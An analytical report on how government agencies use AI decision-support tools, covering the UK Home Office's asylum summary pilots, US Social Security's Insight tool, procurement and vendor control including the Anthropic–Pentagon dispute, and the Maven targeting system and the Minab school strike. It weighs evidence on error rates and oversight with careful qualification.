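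The Home Office published no error rate for the policy search tool. It reported that, of the 39 people who answered its survey, 79% were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately and two (5%) were not. Users considered the information and references sufficient for 82% of their queries. These figures measure satisfaction, and a caseworker may be satisfied with an answer that omits something she did not know to ask about.

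### What the pilots did not measure

The pilots could not show whether the summaries changed decisions. The Home Office compared outcomes for the most common nationality and found no significant difference between caseworkers with and without summaries, but acknowledged that the pilot was too small to test other groups fully. It was also too small to rule out substantial changes overall. If about half of claims succeed, comparing 334 cases with 95 gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 percentage points, even if the two groups of caseworkers are otherwise identical.

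To assess quality, the Home Office reviewed a sample of decisions from each group and found that similar proportions passed. It did not publish the sample size. The barristers argue that it should have checked whether the summaries included the material facts. Reviewing the finished decision is a weak test of this, because the decision may be well reasoned on the facts it mentions even if the summary left out others.

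The Home Office asked caseworkers in 11 interviews whether the summaries had influenced their decisions, and none thought so. This is weak evidence too, because caseworkers who never saw a fact that a summary left out could not report that the omission had influenced them.

The Home Office also did not follow the pilot cases to appeal, where a judge might have found an error. Appeals would provide an assessment from outside the department, though an imperfect one, because people who are granted asylum have no reason to appeal and a claimant may bring new evidence. A more direct test would be to give two groups of caseworkers the same transcripts, add summaries for only one group, and compare the facts they relied on and the decisions they reached.

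Outsiders have had little chance to fill these gaps. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on disputes over access to official information, upheld the Home Office's refusal to release requested information about how it had evaluated pilots of AI tools for asylum applications (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The commissioner did so because the information concerned the formulation of policy and some of it had been supplied in confidence.

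### Rollout and checks on live summaries

The policy search tool reached all decision-making units by July 2025. The summary tool followed on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by Norris (2026), then the minister responsible for asylum. A week earlier, when an MP asked about error rates, Norris gave only the pilot figures.

The Home Office has since disclosed some results from live use under freedom of information law. The fullest account is *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) by Sam Illingworth, who writes a newsletter on AI. According to Illingworth, the department's experts checked 203 summaries after the rollout. Of these, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, with no explanation of what happened to the other 19. Summaries that failed or that somebody flagged went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. If the second review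 is final, the confirmed failure rate was 15% of the 203.

The reviewers score each summary on five criteria, but only two can make it fail. A summary fails if reviewers consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. A low score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, cannot fail it by itself. A reviewer might still call a summary useless because of a serious omission, but the summary of the invented interview that leaves out the brother could pass, since it is consistent with the transcript and gives a rough idea of the case.

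Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation, states that the experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. This figure comes from campaigners, and the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Illingworth reaches roughly the same share by assuming one summary for each of the 17,515 cases the department handles in an average month, or about 70,000 over four months.

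That total is probably too high. The tool had been running for only about three months by the end of July, and 70,000 is more than the entire backlog of 62,171 cases awaiting a first decision in September 2025. If the tool had produced 20,000 summaries, the experts would have checked 1% of them.

The share of summaries that experts check matters more for catching bad summaries than for estimating the failure rate. If the experts chose the 203 summaries at random, they could estimate the rate to within about six percentage points, whether the total was 20,000 or 70,000. But if 22% of all summaries would fail and the experts check 1%, they would catch about two of the 220 bad ones in every 1,000. In the pilot, specialists looked at every summary.

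Caseworkers can also report problems to a feedback inbox, which received seven reports in four months. This could mean that there were few errors, or that caseworkers did not notice them or had no time to report them.

### Why the pilot and live error rates may not be comparable

The live failure rate is higher than the pilot's, as Open Rights Group points out, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or lacked information. In live use, a summary can lack important information and still pass, which would make the live rate lower than the pilot's, all else equal. But reviewers can now also fail an accurate summary because it is not useful, which would raise the live rate.

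The samples may differ too. The specialists reviewed every summary in the pilot, but it is unclear from the available accounts how the experts picked the 203. If they concentrated on difficult claims or on summaries that had drawn complaints, 22% would overstate the failure rate across all cases. The pilot also covered only two units, and the department may have changed the model or the instructions since then. The higher rate therefore does not show that the tool has become less accurate, but the live results also give no reason to think the pilot's 9% is still a good estimate. That was the only error rate ministers had given Parliament before the launch.

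### Relevance as a professional judgement

Choosing the important facts is difficult even for people, as a study of child welfare records in Canada illustrates. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large agency that wanted to know why some families stayed under its supervision so long. They gave 6,031 notes from 100 cases to the language model Llama 3.1. The model summarised each note, then used the summary to judge whether the family or the caseworker had made progress on an activity in the family's plan, such as treatment for drug use. One of the researchers also read and labelled all the notes, and consulted colleagues at the agency on the unclear ones.

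The model agreed with the human labels on 80% of notes from the shortest cases and 73% of notes from the two longest groups. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60 for the shortest cases, 0.40 for long ones and 0.47 for the longest. The notes were about the same length in every group, so note length does not explain the decline. Long cases more often involved courts, outside services and new problems that the plan had not anticipated.

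The model missed about 14% of the relevant notes. In one type of error, it did not connect a hospital's initials and "Form 1", a mental health care term, with a plan for the person to get mental health treatment. An asylum transcript may contain similar clues, such as the local name of a militia or a prison.

In other cases the people themselves were unsure what counted as progress on a plan. One plan called for a mediator to settle a custody dispute, but the caseworker reluctantly mediated between the parents herself. Frontline staff might count this as progress because it helped the family, but managers might not, because mediation was not her job. A reviewer who scores an asylum summary for relevance has to make a similar judgement, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree.

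The error rates do not apply to the Home Office's tools. Llama 3.1 is a small, older model that the agency could run on its own computers to protect families' privacy, and the researchers had removed names that would have helped it follow who did what. The model also had a different task, answering a yes-or-no question about each note. The finding that professional training affected what people counted as relevant applies more widely. Better models might recognise more abbreviations, but somebody would still have to decide what a summary should include. In the Home Office, the people who write the tool's instructions make part of that decision, and the department has refused to publish the instructions, citing cybersecurity and possible abuse of the system.

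### Whether caseworkers still read the transcript

The Home Office says that trained caseworkers decide every claim and the tools only assist them. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document submitted in support of a claim. The department's reason for not telling claimants about the summaries is that caseworkers must still review the full transcript.

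This is a version of the argument that officials keep their authority if they make the final decision. It is stronger here than in cases where a caseworker sees only a score, because the asylum caseworker has access to the transcript and rules require her to read it. If she does, she can correct any of the three kinds of error.

The barristers doubt that a summary can save time if this duty requires the caseworker to study the whole transcript and also check the summary against it. They suspect that caseworkers will rely on the summary instead. Illingworth makes the same point about the 23 minutes, which the Home Office measured as time spent reviewing transcripts.

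Caseworkers may have saved time without skipping anything, because people read a long document faster when they already know what it is about. Pilot users described the summary as a refresher. In a survey by the borders inspectorate, 73% of caseworkers said their unit often or always used an "interview-decide" model, in which the person who conducts the interview also decides the claim. That caseworker has already heard the claimant's story and may notice if the summary leaves out the brother, but someone who takes over a colleague's case has not heard it. The Home Office could help establish whether caseworkers skip material by recording how much of the transcript they open, with and without a summary.

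The inspector's findings on working conditions support the barristers' concern. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) found that 84% of the caseworkers surveyed thought senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and only 2% thought they prioritised quality. Caseworkers typically left the job after about 11 months. The inspectors calculated that 54% of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 met the department's quality standard, while the department put the figure at 62%. The target was 75%.

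The summary tool cannot have caused these results, because the inspection ended before its launch. The results show the conditions caseworkers were already working under, and a caseworker with a quota has good reason to treat a plausible summary as enough. They also show that the process was already unreliable. Inspectors found that some interviewers had asked claimants to keep their answers short and had not explored important facts properly, so even a perfect summary of those interviews would lack those facts.

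Tuckett said relatively little about AI, which he described as in its infancy in asylum casework. He found that the policy search tool's effectiveness and reliability varied. In the survey, 95 of 252 caseworkers had used it. About half of those who gave an opinion on the AI tools they had used agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, and 15% disagreed. Inspectors also found that some staff had inappropriately used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these incidents.

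A caseworker may also never learn that a summary misled her. Tuckett reported that the Home Office could not send data on appeal outcomes back to its decision-making units after it changed its case-management system. The Home Office expected to fix this by the end of 2025. Until it does, a judge could overturn a refusal because the caseworker had missed a crucial fact, and her unit might keep using summaries in the same way.

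### The legal opinion and the campaigners' case

Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson wrote the March 2026 legal opinion, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*. It is an argument by lawyers for a group that campaigns to ban AI in immigration decisions, not a court ruling. The three lawyers relied on public information and did not claim to know how caseworkers use the tools day to day.

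The barristers write that "no issue would arise" if a caseworker used a summary but properly considered all the original material. But they argue that a caseworker who relies on a summary that left out something relevant may have failed in her duty to consider the evidence. The Home Office could also be at fault if it did not adequately investigate the tools' accuracy and effects before adopting them.

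Claimants can get the transcript and recording of their interview, but the Home Office does not tell them that AI has summarised the interview or show them the summary. The barristers' firmest conclusion is that this secrecy is likely to be unlawful, because fairness requires letting people correct errors in material that could affect whether they are sent back to danger. Alsherif and Deen go further than the opinion when they report that it found the tools themselves likely to be unlawful.

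The campaigners want the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. Open Rights Group says nobody checks the quality of the text the policy search tool generates, but Norris told Parliament that experts continue to test the tool with the department's country information team. These statements could both be true if the experts test sample questions but nobody checks the answers caseworkers receive. Alsherif and Deen also complain that caseworkers do not have to verify the tools' output against the source. This is consistent with the duty to read all the evidence, because a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing it line by line with a summary.

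The case for showing claimants the summary does not depend on the tool's exact error rate. The man in the invented interview would notice at once if the summary left out his brother, and he or his lawyer could point this out before the decision. Checking the summary would take time, particularly if it needed translating, and might use up much of the 23 minutes saved. The extra time would be easier to justify for claims that the caseworker intends to refuse.

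The barristers also suggest replacing the summary with an index of the paragraphs where the claimant describes, for example, being tortured. An index can also miss a paragraph, but a caseworker who follows it to the transcript reads the claimant's own words, or the interpreter's.

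## Who understands and controls the system: in-house experts and vendors

Several parties often share control of a decision-support system, and they can control it in different ways. The Home Office writes the instructions for its asylum tools, but one company helped develop the tools and, according to Open Rights Group, another made the language model they run on. A caseworker who wanted to know why a summary left out an important fact might have to ask all three.

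Take an invented example in which a city's housing department buys a model that ranks tenants' repair requests by urgency.

| Control over | What the holder decides | Who holds it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The data | Which records the model uses, and who may see or copy them | The housing department |
| The model and its updates | What the model predicts, and when a new version replaces the old one | The vendor |
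| The explanation of outputs | What colleagues hear about why a request got its rank | The one analyst who has learned how the model works |
| The terms of use | The purposes for which the department may use the rankings | The vendor's licence, which forbids using them in evictions |

If the vendor releases an update that gives less weight to damp, tenants in damp flats will wait longer, even though the city's records and the licence haven't changed. The department could discover this by comparing the new rankings with the old ones, but only if it had kept them. The vendor would have changed the order of repairs while the department still had formal authority over every one.

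### Tools built inside the Social Security Administration

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) developed its own tools for checking disability decisions. About 1,500 judges in 162 offices hear appeals from people whose claims the agency has refused, and the agency's Appeals Council reviews the judges' decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the council's staff came to build software for this work. It is an insiders' account, since Glaze, an SSA lawyer, created the main tool and his co-author Ray helped run the council's office.

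The office began by improving its records. Analysts had been describing problems in judges' decisions in free text. Members of the council drew up a decision tree covering about 2,000 types of decision, and the office built it into a form that analysts filled in for each case. The answers showed which rules judges misapplied most often, and where. The office concluded that nearly all the errors were inadvertent. People had adopted shortcuts that usually, but not always, produced a correct decision. The office used these findings in training and rewrote unclear guidance.

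Glaze proposed the main tool, Insight, in 2015. It reads the text of a decision, compares it with the agency's data on the claimant, and flags about 30 kinds of possible error. For example, if a decision cites a regulation that applies only to people of a certain age, Insight checks the claimant's date of birth. Staff who draft decisions can run it before a judge issues them, and the council's staff can run it on decisions under appeal. Insight does not recommend a result, and users see an on-screen reminder that a flag is only a starting point.

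Somebody therefore drafts the decision before Insight reviews it, much as Douglas County's caseworkers discussed a report before they opened its risk score. A flag about a claimant's age is also easier to check than a risk score of 12, because the user can look up the date of birth.

Two other tools changed the order in which staff worked on cases. One grouped similar cases so that staff could look up the relevant rules once per batch. The other estimated each claimant's chance of winning, and the office moved likely awards up the queue. Staff were not shown the estimates, to avoid prejudicing their decisions. The model marked 10% of cases as likely awards, although only 2.5–3% normally ended in a fully favourable decision, so at most three in ten of its picks were right. The errors did little harm because a wrong pick only meant that staff read a case early, but the same accuracy would be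 indefensible in a model that recommended refusals.

### Measured results and the value of in-house knowledge

In internal SSA studies, use of Insight was associated with better decisions and faster processing. In an early 2017 trial, Insight did not slow the work down, and a large majority of the users who answered a survey found its flags accurate and easy to interpret. But staff in that trial chose whether to use Insight, and more careful staff may have been keener to use it. Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy have been limited.

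The office completed 94 cases per staff member in the 2009 fiscal year and 161 in 2017, a rise of 71%. Glaze and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical targets, a reorganised flow of cases, and training that made new staff fully productive in five months instead of 18. Insight cannot explain the rise, because the office did not fully deploy it until late 2017. The higher output freed people to work on analytics, to which the office eventually assigned about 6% of its staff.

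The in-house developers knew that every decision sets out its findings in a fixed order, which made the text much easier for software to read. Experienced lawyers on staff could label the examples used to train the models. The office could also clarify a vague rule before writing a flag for it, whereas an outside vendor would have had to guess which reading the agency preferred.

This gave the team considerable authority, because each flag reflects a view of what a good decision contains. The Social Security case fits Bovens and Zouridis's argument that discretion moves to system designers, except that these designers had worked on disability cases. The team's position was also insecure. The office could hire only lawyers, so it looked for ones with a background in statistics or computing, and at first it avoided drawing attention to the work. These staff still have no clear path to promotion,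 so the agency could lose much of this knowledge if a few of them leave.

### How Dutch intelligence officers became curators

People inside an agency can also gain authority over a model they did not build and cannot fully explain. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022), in *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king*, followed the Dutch police for 31 months as they introduced a learning algorithm to predict crime. Intelligence officers had the job of translating its predictions for police managers.

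The officers began as messengers who passed on the algorithm's predictions. They then became interpreters, who explained what the predictions meant, and finally curators, who replaced some predictions with their own judgement. Waardenburg and colleagues attribute this growing role to the algorithm's opacity. The officers could not find out why it predicted a crime, so they had no explanation to pass on and supplied their own. They understood the algorithm only a little better than the managers did, but that was enough to make them influential.

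In a simplified illustration, the algorithm predicts burglaries in four neighbourhoods tonight. A messenger sends the manager all four. An interpreter adds that a known burglar has moved back to one of them, which may have nothing to do with the prediction. A curator removes two neighbourhoods that look implausible and adds one the algorithm did not pick. The manager sends patrols to those three and may think the algorithm chose them all.

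Through their control of the explanation, the officers had come to control the recommendation. An override log would not show this, because the manager followed the list she received. In this case, power went to intermediaries, who were neither frontline officials nor system designers.

The study cannot show whether the officers' choices were better than the algorithm's. They may well have been, because the officers could know things missing from the data, as team leaders did at Peru's environmental agency. But if the police judged the algorithm by the crimes that patrols prevented, they would also be judging the officers' changes to its predictions. They would need to keep the original predictions to separate the two.

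### What contracts leave with the vendor

When an agency buys a system, the contract largely determines who controls it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four US agencies. The sample is not representative, but officials at all four agencies, and at the Commerce Department, described similar problems with securing data rights, finding technical experts and testing the systems they had bought.

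The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) made two of the purchases. One system estimated storm damage from aerial images. Sharing its outputs with state and other federal agencies would have helped them with disaster recovery, but FEMA had not obtained the right to do so. The other helped write local plans for reducing damage from future disasters. FEMA bought it through an existing contract to meet a deadline, and the contract's terms did not let FEMA require the vendor to test the system after the award. FEMA has since retired both systems.

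FEMA had failed to secure the rights it later needed, and the early contracts for Maven, a military system that identifies possible targets, lacked requirements that would have let the government hold vendors to account. The officials did not describe a vendor breaking its promises in either case. Vendors may also invoke trade secrets in court, but an agency that never contracted for access is in a weak position long before any lawsuit.

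Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that they lacked the expertise to set good criteria for choosing the vendor of a benefit-claims tool. FEMA staff noticed that the damage model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, but they did not document what they told the vendor, so another office using the same contract might have to rediscover the problem. None of the four agencies required its staff to record such lessons.

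Agencies can get better terms if they know what they need. The General Services Administration's contract language for its own chatbot platform sets out who owns the data and limits vendors' access to users' conversations. The Army rejected a proposal to license targeting software for about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total, and is looking for a cheaper arrangement.

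### Who gets consulted

For *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues interviewed 16 people at three US agencies about how they decide whether to build or adopt an AI tool. Twelve were agency leaders or worked in research and development, two led frontline teams, and two were frontline workers. Some were frustrated that they could not examine the ethics of tools from private companies. They said procurement contracts gave those companies little reason to be open about how they developed and evaluated their models.

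Frontline workers had some say, but often only after their leaders already favoured a tool. Leaders and developers spoke of "convincing" workers of its value, and the reasons they gave for workers' doubts did not always match the workers' own. The agencies had little or no contact about AI design with the communities they served. Most interviewees had minimal experience of community outreach and did not know which groups to approach. They also lacked contact with legal experts when creating or adopting tools, even though some worried that a tool's output might be used as evidence in court for or against the agency.

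Some leaders and scientists in these agencies wanted more community involvement and more careful thought about design choices, but their colleagues sometimes ignored them.

Kawakami and colleagues approached 19 agencies, but only three took part, and contacts inside each agency suggested whom to interview. Agencies that consult nobody may have been less willing to talk about it, so practice elsewhere could be worse. The evidence on frontline workers' views is thin because it comes from so few of them. The gap between developers and users was probably smaller at the Social Security Administration, where the lawyer who invented Insight came from the staff who would use it.

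### Whether a new vendor changes what an agency notices

An agency that uses a language model to summarise or compare documents also depends on what the model emphasises. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* that changing vendors can therefore change what an agency notices. They gave several chatbots a detailed checklist and asked them to analyse a Biden-era rule on which countries could access advanced American AI. All the models identified the rule as a national security document. ChatGPT and Claude also picked out its cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements, while Grok focused mainly on export controls.

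The article draws on a larger study, Carvão, Adler and colleagues' *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026). Six commercial models scored policies from 0 to 100 on how strongly they addressed five goals, including national security, civil rights and competition. The researchers compared these with scores from their own program, which measures how closely a policy's passages resemble written definitions of each goal. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law about the power of large online platforms, the program gave 50 for competition and 39 for industrial policy. Gemini gave 100 and 2.5, and Grok gave 100 and 0.

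The study shows that the models answered differently, but it does not establish which answers were right. The program measures similarity of wording rather than what a law does, and the researchers accept that this kind of method tends to push scores towards the middle. Its score of 39 for industrial policy may therefore be too high, and Grok's zero could be defensible for a law that is mainly about competition.

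The evidence that these differences are stable is also weaker than the article suggests. The article says that the pattern held in 883 further documents and that this distinguishes it from an effect of the prompt. But the researchers used a consistent prompt structure and left tests of other prompts to future work. The article also says that the Chinese model Kimi behaved like Grok, whereas the study groups Kimi with GPT and Claude because it spread its scores more widely.

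If an agency replaces its model and the new one mentions privacy clauses less often, staff who read only the summaries will see fewer privacy problems, even if neither model has a fixed outlook. An update from the same vendor could have the same effect. Carvão and colleagues recommend that agencies record the model, version and prompts they use, and any checks of the model's performance. A stronger safeguard would be to run both models on the same few hundred files and have someone who knows the subject read the cases where the results differ.

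### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The best-known recent dispute between a government and an AI vendor was over terms of use. In July 2025 the US Defense Department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contract still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion.

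In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. The department said it needed the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

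On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation went further than cancelling a contract, because it also barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The department had relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI use.

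On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the department continue to remove Claude.

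On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant it because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

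### Who should set the limits on use

The first argument for the government's side is accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a department's budget, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. If each vendor adds its own limits to those in law, what the military may do will depend partly on whose software it buys. Commanders also need to know that a vendor's limits will not stop a tool from performing a lawful task during an operation.

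Anthropic's side can reply that companies normally choose what to sell and on what terms, and that customers who dislike the terms can buy elsewhere. "Lawful" is also a less secure limit than it sounds, because legislators may not have considered what a new technology makes possible, and the executive often acts on its own reading of the law before a court has reviewed it, as the Trump administration did with its 2025 immigration detention policy.

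The two positions are partly compatible. A government can decide which uses are lawful without forcing a particular company to assist with all of them, as long as it has other suppliers. The harder question is what a government may do to a company that refuses. Declining to renew a contract leaves both sides free, but a designation that also covers the company's other customers pressures every contractor to accept the department's terms.

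Judge Katsas was concerned more about control over the model than about the terms of use. A vendor that can alter a model after delivery could enforce limits the customer never agreed to. The department could reduce the risk of a hidden change with a contract that let it keep a fixed version and test each update before installing it, though the two sides would still disagree about autonomous weapons.

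Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, object to leaving the decision to either a cabinet secretary or corporate executives. They argue that procurement is displacing lawmaking and public rulemaking, where outsiders can see a proposal and comment on it. They also suspect that the six-month phase-out shows the department was applying pressure and did not see Claude as a real danger. The phase-out is weak evidence of motive because, by their account, Claude is built into Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon products that agencies use widely, and removing it would take time even if the danger were real.

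They want Congress to bar contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or to make the department certify that it does not use AI in those ways. Congress restricted purchases from certain Chinese companies in a 2019 defence law. A statute would apply to every vendor, so the limits would stay the same when the department switched vendors. But someone in government would still have to check how the department was using the models.

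In the long term, Goodwin and Salem want civil servants to design and develop the AI tools the government needs. The Social Security Administration built its Insight tool this way, but Insight cost millions of dollars over several years and relied largely on simple forms of machine learning. Building a general-purpose language model is a far larger project, and companies now develop nearly all the leading ones. Most agencies could more realistically hire people who know the agency's work well enough to test a vendor's model, and sign contracts that allow this testing.

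## Military command: the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is Palantir software that helps American military commands find possible targets and plan strikes on them. It is one of the military products that have relied on Claude. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Maven is a fuller example of human–AI teaming than any of the civilian systems. A child protection team reads a risk score once, whereas Maven's users check the software's output, choose among its suggestions, and get further suggestions based on their choices.

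In 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding Maven data from 179 sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

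### The division of work

The table combines descriptions from CSIS, Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible targets | Combines data feeds and labels objects in images | Analysts confirm or reject the labels |
| Building a list | Sorts and ranks candidates | Intelligence staff keep the target records and the "no strike" list of places such as schools |
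| Planning a strike | Suggests and ranks available units and weapons | Specialists and planners choose among the options |
| Approval | Passes the request along the chain of command | A lawyer advises and a commander decides |
| Afterwards | Gathers damage reports and can produce a new list | Analysts judge the damage |

Defense Department policy requires people to select all targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

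Accounts of Claude's role differ. Defense One describes it as an interface that helps the other components work together and does not itself recommend targets. Air Force Times reports that it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If Air Force Times is right, the lawyer is in a similar position to the caseworker who receives a recommendation with a paragraph of reasons ready to paste.

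### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven's efficiency comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Soldiers practised the whole process, from finding possible targets and ruling out unlawful ones to firing live rounds at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as the 2003 Iraq invasion's urgent-target cell, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

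Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. They studied how the Army managed to build the system and deliberately left out details of how it is used. They do not explain how anyone established that the two cells performed equally well, and they give no error rate for either.

The comparison may also be uneven, because the 2003 figure seems to include people who supported the cell, while the modern figure covers only the cell itself. At least 21 companies contributed software to the exercises, and Palantir's engineers worked beside the soldiers. Other people supplied the satellite images and maintained the computer-vision models. Even if a full count put the modern team at 200, the reduction in staff would be large, but some of it would come from two decades of improvements in sensors and networks.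 An exercise with practice targets cannot show how often a small team would mistake a civilian building for a military one.

Later accounts have dropped some of these qualifications. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people in 2022 did work that had required 2,000 in 2003. Its summary cites the 2024 study for this, so it is not a second measurement. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* then applied the figure to the war in Iran, reporting that AI had "apparently" cut a team of 2,000 analysts to about 20. No published count of Central Command's wartime staff supports that claim.

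Targeting sped up gradually. The digital targeting process took 743 minutes in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise in December 2020, according to MeriTalk. Army leaders now hope firing units will be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 people split those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

The exercises also provide some evidence that users don't always rely on the software. Probasco reports that operators switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling, and that soldiers worked with developers to improve one that did worse when the weather changed. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, support their caution. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. These figures measure how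 accurately Maven identifies objects, not whether a commander should attack them, and newer versions may do better.

### The campaign in Iran

Central Command had been using Maven in real strikes for at least two years before the war. In 2024 its chief technology officer said machine-learning algorithms had helped identify targets in Iraq. Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, calls this the first such public statement by the US military about individual strikes. The department later acknowledged one civilian casualty from the strikes in Iraq.

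The campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was far larger. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. According to Klare, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, but does not explain how it made the comparison. Air Force Times reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates that day, so it may not have produced all 1,000. Many of the sites were probably on lists that people had compiled over years of war planning. The rate of strikes also does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because much of the review could have happened before the war.

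### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles from an American airstrike had killed 157 people there, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

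President Trump said on 7 March, without offering evidence, that Iran was responsible. The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and ProPublica noted that the United States was the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. An unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026) that the military had opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the US at fault. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported that, as of September, the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

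**Outdated data.** Sources briefed on the preliminary findings said that Central Command had created the coordinates from old intelligence from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that did not show the school. The school building had once been part of a base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the rest of the base. Satellite images analysed by the Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), show separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. The school also had its own website.

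Someone in the military may have known that the site was a school. The Decoder, drawing on newspaper investigations, reports that the military missed a note identifying it as one, and describes flaws in the DIA's target databases. The missed note resembles an omission in an asylum summary.

Early reports played down the role of AI. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the people who build target lists from intelligence and satellite photographs. These sources believed the base had been on such a list in advance. Klare, by contrast, reports that the site had entered an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, according to the preliminary assessment.

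A later Bloomberg investigation suggests how both accounts could be true. According to EconoTimes's summary, people involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it in its recommended targets for the first day. On this account, people made the error and Maven repeated it in its recommendations. The sources also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

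Albergotti reports that human reviewers normally check each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can request a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab, but reviewers who saw only the outdated record would have had little reason to.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, according to Bloomberg's sources. Air Force Times reports that in February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre by about 90% and Central Command's casualty assessment team from ten people to one. The cuts may have removed a check that would have caught the error, but no published finding establishes this.

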